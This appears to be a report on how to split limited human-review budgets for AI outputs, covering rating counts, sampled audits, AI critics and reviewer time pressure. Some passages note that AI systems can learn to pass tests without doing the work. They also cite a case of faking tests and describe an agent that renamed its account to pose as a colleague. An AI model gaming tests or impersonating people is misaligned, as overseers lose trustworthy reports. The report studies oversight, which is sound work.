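The same calculation shows whether a second and third rater are worth paying for. Dorner and Hardt studied how to find the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, with a fixed budget of noisy labels. If each rater is correct with probability $p$, a majority vote of three multiplies $2p-1$ by $1+2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1.5. A label's value grows with the square of $2p-1$, so the vote raises it by a factor of at most 2.25 but costs three times as much. They prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. In a numerical search of nearly five billion combinations of settings, this also held for small budgets.

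Dorner and Hardt's result has exceptions, such as when labeling mistakes systematically favor the worse classifier or when items are expensive. Sheng and colleagues concentrate on expensive items. If preparing an item costs as much as one rating, then by the calculation above, three raters per item are about as good value as one when raters are 70% accurate. When raters are 90% accurate, preparation has to cost about four times as much as a rating for three to match one. Outputs from an AI system cost little to generate, but prompts can take time to write, as when Meta's raters wrote their own for *Llama 2*. Reading time doesn't count as preparation, because every rater has to read the item.

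Sheng and colleagues tested repeated labeling on 12 datasets, using simulated labelers who were wrong at a set rate, and trained decision trees on the results. When preparing an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per item beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. In one example, also with 60% accuracy, relabeling 100 existing items beat buying new items that cost nothing to prepare. With 50 items and 80% accuracy, buying new items was better.

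The second result with free items fits the calculation, but the first does not. The calculation assumes that a model can average out random mistakes across items, which a decision tree may do badly. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in which single labels on more items worked better for training modern language models at realistic error rates.

The size of the budget may also matter. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on a mix of correct labels and cheap labels written by a much smaller model. They assumed that a correct label cost ten times as much as a cheap one.

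| Budget, in correct labels | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| 64 or less | Cheap labels only |
| 256 to 512 | Many cheap labels, then some correct ones |
| 1,024 or more | Correct labels only |

Cheap labels with more mistakes are useful when the budget is too small to buy enough correct labels to teach the task, but a large budget makes them unnecessary. If human ratings follow the same pattern, a project with a million comparisons should buy slower ratings than a pilot with a few hundred. But a small model makes different mistakes from a hurried person, and neither Mallen and Belrose nor Sheng and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons.

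### Very fast labels

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, took the case for short ratings to its limit. They showed raters a stream of images at a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, say, a dog. They told the raters that they expected mistakes. People react about 0.4 seconds after an image appears, by which time several others have gone past, so a single keypress leaves it unclear which image the rater meant. The researchers solved this as follows:

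1. Show the same images to several raters, each in a different random order.
2. For each keypress, spread the probability over the images that appeared roughly 0.4 seconds earlier.
3. Add up the probabilities across raters. An image that several raters reacted to stands out, because its neighbors were different each time.

With five raters, the fast method took 0.5 seconds of work per image, compared with 5.1 seconds for three raters at their own pace. In both cases, 97% of the images selected were right, but the fast method found only 81% of the target images, against 96% for the slow one. Ten fast raters also found 96%, using a fifth of the slow method's rater time.

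The method also worked on short texts. Raters saw news articles averaging 105 words for two seconds each and reacted to those on a given topic, such as housing. Two fast raters were about as precise as three self-paced ones, but found 81% of the relevant articles instead of 94%.

The method worked badly when raters had to notice that something was missing. When asked to react to images without a dog, they found 31% of them. To reach 90%, Krishna and colleagues had to slow the stream to half a second per image, which made the method only twice as fast as the usual one. A person can spot a dog at a glance but has to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Fast labeling is therefore better suited to checking whether an AI answer is in the right language than to checking whether it is free of errors.

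In a study by Sigurdsson and colleagues, raters spent an average of 14.1 seconds watching a video at double speed and 1.15 seconds on each question about it. When asked one question per viewing, they took 8.6 minutes to answer all 52 questions and found 56% of the activities in the videos. When asked all 52 after one viewing, they took 1.1 minutes and found 45%.

The researchers then repeated the quick version with new raters and counted an activity as present if anyone marked it. Raters found 85% of the activities in five quick passes, which took 6.3 minutes in total, and 67% with an improved version of the one-question method, which took 7.1 minutes. The advantage grew with video length. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be to ask several questions each time a rater reads an answer.

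If each pass had independently found 45% of the activities, five passes would have found 95%. The shortfall suggests that different raters tend to miss the same activities, but the comparison is rough because the 45% comes from an earlier trial. Longer passes didn't help either. Requiring a yes or no to every question raised the time per pass from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes, but the share of activities found fell from 63% to 56%.

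### How many ratings a model evaluation needs

Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label, the one most raters in the population would choose. Evaluations of safety or offensiveness often measure instead how many people object to an output, and one rating per item gives very little information about that. Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026).

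Pandita and colleagues simulated evaluations by resampling datasets in which many people had rated each item. Ratings for systems A and B came from the same pool as those of a reference panel, but 30% of B's were altered at random. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that showed A to be significantly better.

| Dataset | Measure | Ratings needed | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
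| Safety of conversations | Majority verdict matches the panel's | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety of conversations | Difference in the shares choosing each label | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity of comments | Majority verdict matches the panel's | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity of comments | Difference in the shares choosing each label | 1,000 | 20 |

The best number of ratings per item therefore depends on both the dataset and the question. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found a similar spread across seven datasets. For the difference in shares, the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 200 ratings (one per item) to 10,000 (100 per item).

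The simulations also show that reusing raters increases the number of ratings needed. In the toxicity data, each batch of 20 comments was rated by a single group of people. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this and drew raters separately for every comment, 500 ratings seemed enough for the majority measure. When they kept the groups together, it took 2,500. A strict rater is strict on all 20 comments, so those 20 ratings provide less information than 20 from different people.

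### Adaptive allocation

Giving every item the same number of raters and minutes wastes some of them on easy cases. Adaptive allocation first rates every item cheaply, then spends the rest of the budget where it seems to be needed. In the simplest version, two raters judge each item and a third judges it only if they disagree. Two raters who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of items, so the average item needs 2.32 ratings. This gives the same verdicts as a majority of three raters with 23% fewer ratings, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

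With more labels per item, it becomes harder to tell which items are doubtful. Sheng and colleagues first tried sending extra labels to the items whose labels were most evenly split, but in the long run this did worse than treating all items equally. If labels are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other is practically settled, but it still looks divided and keeps getting more labels. An item with three identical wrong labels never gets another, because its labels all agree.

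They replaced this rule with an estimate of the probability that the current majority label is wrong, which falls as labels accumulate. They also trained models on the labels collected so far and prioritized items on which the models were unsure. At 60% label accuracy, the resulting classifiers averaged 73.7% accuracy across the 12 datasets when all items were treated equally, 76.4% with the probability estimate, 78.8% with model uncertainty and 79.5% with both.

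*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) collects labels for each item until the estimated confidence passes a threshold. In simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, this covered about 50% more items in one setting and 23% more in another, where raters were less reliable.

An AI system can also provide cheap first ratings. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels everything, a critic model flags likely errors, and people review those. If the critic were perfect and the model 85% accurate, people would need to check only 15% of items. Because critics miss some errors, the paper recommends a larger human budget. A 10% buffer almost eliminated the loss in accuracy of the model trained on the labels on four of six datasets.

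These methods can fail on misleading items, because raters can agree on a wrong verdict. On the misleading items in the first table, two one-minute raters both choose the wrong answer 48% of the time, and no third rater sees the items where they do. Sending a random sample of uncontested items for a careful rating as well can catch some of these errors.

Random selection also matters for testing, since careful ratings of only the doubtful items would distort the average. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for splitting a budget between cheap, possibly biased raters and expensive, trusted ones while keeping the average unbiased. In methods of this kind, every item has a known chance of going to a trusted rater, with a higher chance for doubtful items. If an item had a one-in-ten chance, the difference between its trusted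 and cheap ratings counts ten times, to represent similar items that no trusted rater checked. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the largest savings on tasks where some items were much harder than others.

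## Reviewing long and complex outputs on a limited budget

The calculations about dividing a labeling budget assume that a rater can judge an item in the minutes available, which is often untrue of long outputs. A rater with five minutes for a 10,000-word report has to leave most of it unread, and even an hour may not be enough to check its claims.

### How much five minutes covers

At 238 words a minute, a rater needs 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word report once. In five minutes, the rater can read about 1,190 words, or 12% of the report, with no time left for checking. If the report contains one serious error that is equally likely to be anywhere, the rater has a 12% chance of reaching it.

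Some errors show up only when a rater compares two passages, for example when the summary gives a different figure from the table it relies on. If each passage could be anywhere in the output, the chance that the rater has read both is roughly the square of the share of the output they read.

| Minutes | Share of the report read | Chance of having read both passages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 1% |
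| 15 | 36% | 13% |
| 30 | 71% | 51% |
| 42 | 100% | 100% |

Increasing review time from 15 to 30 minutes doubles the chance that a reviewer reaches a single bad passage, but quadruples the chance that they read both of two passages that contradict each other.

Reports with many errors are easier to catch than reports with few. Suppose a rater notices half the errors in the text they read. In five minutes, the rater finds at least one error 6% of the time if the report contains one, 17% of the time if it contains three, and 46% of the time if it contains ten. A rater who finds no errors in a mostly correct report has learned little about it.

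Checking takes much longer than reading. If the report makes 100 factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, checking them adds three hours and 20 minutes, for a total of about four hours. Raters can save time by reading the summary and then only the passages that support its main conclusions. This works if the summary accurately represents the report, but the same AI system usually wrote both.

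### Fifty minutes on a short program

Careful review of even a short output can take most of an hour. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors to find problems in answers that were mostly Python code. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline an item, which they did 4% of the time. They took a median of about 50 minutes per item, including the time to write a critique, whereas the programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes.

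To have known bugs to test reviewers against, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also supposed to confirm that an AI critic, a language model that writes critiques, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. Different contractors then reviewed the altered code. AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, even though the rule favored bugs that the critics sometimes missed.

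McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: reviewers without AI help made fewer comments, some did not know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Longer reviews might fix the first problem but not the second. The researchers also think that some people could surely outperform the critics, so the result describes typical paid reviewers rather than the best available.

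The programs in this study were short and did not span several files. If review time grew in proportion to length, a program ten times as long would take more than eight hours to review. The review might well take even longer, because the reviewer would also have to check how the parts interact.

### When volume grows faster than review

Software companies keep unusually good records of review because developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year.

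| Measure | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the changes were also larger. If each reviewer spent as many hours on review as before, and median size is a fair guide to average size, their time per line fell by about 70%.

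The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, because total volume grew to 3.1 times its original level while the share with a comment fell from 39% to about 21%. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, as their share grew from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

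The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss service failures, code that will be hard to maintain, and defects that nobody has found yet. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so volume may grow more slowly elsewhere.

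Reviewers' attention may have declined similarly in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports an analysis of projects run by AI developers and other organizations with notable AI work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. By June 2026, however, human reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line on those pull requests as in early 2024, and 36% as many on those with signs of AI use. They may have been skimming, or more of the code may have been routine.

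Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% to decide which changes deserved attention. The survey does not show that AI review removes the difficulty of rising volume. Most developers (89%) also check whether the AI comments on a pull request are valid, which takes time.

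AI systems are also completing longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It estimated the length at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

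Longer tasks can leave longer records to review. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with tools such as web browsers, had failed. They dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters because no person or model reads that much in one pass. At six characters per word, counting spaces, such a record has at least 33,000 words, which would take an average reader at least two hours and 20 minutes.

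### What a sample of audits can detect

An organization that cannot review everything carefully can audit a random sample. Suppose it audits 5% of outputs, and an audit catches 60% of the flaws in front of it. Each flawed output then has a 3% chance of detection (0.05 × 0.60). If there are 20 flawed outputs, the chance of detecting at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.60)^{20} = 46\%$$

The calculation treats each audit's success as independent of the others. The chance depends heavily on how common the flaws are.

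| Flawed outputs | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

Auditing is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an AI system often makes the same mistake, but it would miss a single disastrous output 97% of the time.

The result depends on the audited share multiplied by the catch rate, so an organization can choose between many quick audits and a few thorough ones. The table shows ways to divide 50 hours of auditing among 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed, using assumed catch rates.

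| Audits | Time per audit | Flaws caught when audited | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 hours | 80% | 33% |
| 50 | 1 hour | 60% | 46% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 35% | 51% |
| 200 | 15 minutes | 15% | 46% |

On a limited budget, auditors will check too few outputs if they spend very long on each one, and miss too many flaws if they work very quickly. The best audit length depends on how fast the share of flaws they catch rises with time. An organization could estimate this by planting known flaws and timing its auditors, much as McAleese and colleagues planted bugs.

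An audit that finds no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. If 5% of all outputs were flawed and reviewers caught 60% of the flawed ones they checked, an audit of 50 outputs would still find nothing 22% of the time. If 10% were flawed, it would find nothing about 5% of the time.

*Comprehension Audits* applies sampling to people's understanding of AI-assisted research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI to answer. If they could not explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

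The paper calculates how many random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming an audit never misses a failure. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for audits that catch 60% of failures.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits needed if none overlook a failure | Audits needed at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 29 |
| 10% | 44 | 75 |
| 5% | 90 | 152 |

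The paper suggests limiting each meeting to, for example, 90 minutes. Seventeen meetings would then take up to 25.5 hours, multiplied by the number of people in the room, and the auditors would need more time to study the work beforehand. No company has tried the scheme, so its real catch rate is unknown.

Auditors are more likely to find flaws if they choose items that look risky, such as large changes that drew no human comments. In the earlier example, if this makes a flawed output three times as likely to be audited without increasing the total number of audits, the chance of detecting at least one of the 20 flaws rises from 46% to 85%. As with adaptive allocation, the organization still needs to choose some items at random.

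### AI critiques

An AI critique can save reviewers time because checking faults that the AI has pointed out takes less time than searching for them. In one part of their study, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form already filled in with an AI critic's comments. Contractors often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were no more comprehensive than the AI critic's own critiques, but they included fewer invented or trivial problems.

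Raters spend time checking problems that the critic invented. At its standard setting, the critic flagged an average of four passages per answer. If a rater needs three minutes to check each one, that takes 12 minutes, about a quarter of the time contractors spent on a critique. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers built a method for adjusting this balance, but they didn't know which setting would help raters most. A rater who checks only the flagged passages will also miss whatever the critic missed.

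Critics can help decide which outputs deserve a second look. McAleese and colleagues ran one on a large share of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, the researchers showed the answer and the critique to a second person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

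Per 100 answers rated a second time, raters downgraded 24 instead of 6. The difference comes partly from which answers the critic chose and partly from the criticism shown to the rater, and the comparison does not separate the two. There was also no gold label, so some raters may have accepted a false criticism. The researchers warn that critics could add their own shared errors to the ratings.

### AI advice under time pressure

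Advice that gives a verdict is quicker to use than a critique, but also quicker to accept without thinking. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use such advice when they are in a hurry. Participants played doctors who had to choose a medicine for each alien patient using its symptoms and a set of rules. The best medicine earned one point and a correct but inferior one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so following it blindly would earn an average of 0.70 points per puzzle.

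In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. About half saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. In the table, "bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants accepted.

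| When people saw the advice | Timer | Points per puzzle | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After their own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After their own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people earned 1.08 points a minute when they saw the advice with the puzzle, compared with 0.83 when they answered before seeing it and 0.70 without advice. The timer nearly halved the time per puzzle and lowered the score by only 0.03 points. But people who saw the advice with the puzzle followed 59% of the bad recommendations under time pressure, compared with 41% without it. Good advice made up for most of this loss, because the AI system was usually right.

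Average accuracy can therefore hide the effect that matters most in supervising AI systems. A rater who sees an AI verdict before reading an output may work faster and score almost as well overall, but accept more of the outputs the AI got wrong. Asking raters for their own verdict first limits this, though it added 14 seconds per puzzle in the experiment.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave weaker support. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle followed 56% of the bad advice with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which would have hidden part of the effect.

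Some people relied on bad AI advice much more than others, and their behavior in the first half of a session predicted their behavior in the second. Among those who followed the most bad advice, answering before seeing the advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The rest did about as well when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but an employer could in principle use a rater's record to choose when to show AI advice. The puzzles' rules also all fit on the screen, which makes them easier to verify than most long AI outputs.

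### More minutes with a system that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave people more time and tested whether they could do better than simply trusting an AI system. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI system was usually but not always right, and its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

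Participants gave their own answer, questioned the system in a chat window, and then gave a final answer, typically spending about seven minutes per question. They were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the system's initial answers.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the system's initial answer was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most useful.

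The second study allowed much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. Participants read an AI answer with its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The AI answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%.

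The participants spent around 1,700 hours on research in total and were, at best, as accurate as if they had accepted every AI answer. They also became more confident in the AI answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Partway through the study, the researchers began offering some participants $15 for each correct answer, but the group without the list scored 74% with or without this offer.

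Research can be useful even if it leaves a rater no more accurate than one who accepts everything, because accepting everything gives a false positive rate of 100%. If research exposes some of the system's errors but also leads the rater to reject some correct answers, total accuracy can stay the same. When choosing which outputs to release, catching errors might matter more than losing those correct answers. But participants grew more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that many used the time to collect support for what the AI system had already told them.

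These results also cast doubt on part of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both people and the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data on questions that required specialist knowledge and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. People using the assistant may have done well mainly by answering on their own when they knew the subject and trusting the assistant when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the AI system knows everything the rater knows.

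The OpenAI study is more encouraging, perhaps because a critic points to a specific line of code that a programmer can run or look up. In Recchia's studies, the AI gave a conclusion about a legal or medical question, and people had to judge reasoning in a field they did not know. AI help seems most useful when checking it is much easier than producing it, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

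### Cheaper checks and their costs

A developer can ask an AI system for outputs that are easier to check. If a report gives an exact quotation and its location for each claim, a look-up might take 30 seconds instead of two minutes, so the 100 claims in the earlier example would take 50 minutes to check instead of 200. Checking quotations shows whether a source contains the words, but not whether the source is reliable or whether the report left out contrary evidence. Training a system to write checkable answers can also make it less capable, as Kirchner and colleagues found with math problems.

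Splitting an output among raters makes each job shorter. Nine people could read the 10,000-word report between them in under five minutes each, but nobody would see a contradiction between two people's sections. Having someone read every pair of sections would take 36 readings of two sections each, or about five and a half hours in total. One person could read the whole report in 42 minutes, and would only have to remember the earlier sections to notice a contradiction. Splitting works better when the parts are independent, such as separate answers or separate citations.

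Once written, automated tests can check every output with almost no human time, but they catch only the faults that their writers anticipated. AI systems can also learn during training to pass the tests without doing the work properly. The programs that Wen and colleagues studied could pass simple tests and still be wrong, and *Comprehension Audits* cites a case of AI systems faking tests.

Tests also make audits less likely to detect a flaw. If tests remove 14 of the 20 flawed outputs in the earlier example, auditing 5% of the remaining outputs has a 17% chance of detecting any of the six flaws left, instead of 46%. To get back to 46%, the organization would have to audit about 16% of outputs. The remaining flaws are also the ones the tests missed, and auditors may find them hard to spot as well.

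An organization can also reserve careful review for outputs where a mistake would be expensive. If a review costs $R$, a share $f$ of outputs are flawed, a review catches a share $c$ of flaws, and an uncaught flaw costs $L$, then review pays for itself when

$$L > \frac{R}{f\,c}$$

A 50-minute review by someone paid $60 an hour costs $50. If 5% of outputs are flawed and a review catches 60% of the flaws, the review is worthwhile when a missed flaw would cost more than about $1,670. A cheap first check that doubles the share of flawed outputs among those sent for review would halve that threshold.

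Such selection can greatly reduce the work of reviewing an agent's record. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner, through a company's chat system. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The record contains 201 events, but only two of them, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who looked at those two events would have found the problem.

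A reviewer who examined only AI agents' outside actions or final answer would often find errors late. In one study, researchers had a language model, Claude, read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and locate where each error began. Claude traced 71 of the errors to the agents' goals, plans, notes or beliefs, and only two to files or outside services. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible two-thirds of a run later.

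In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer could look for such contradictions instead of reading everything. But the sample contained no successful runs, so we cannot tell how often reviewers would find similar contradictions in those, and each false alarm would take up their time.

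Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts takes even less time, since a plan is much shorter than the record of the work. But at most 37 of the 95 errors began while agents were settling what the task was or making and revising plans, and some of those came too late for an early review to catch.
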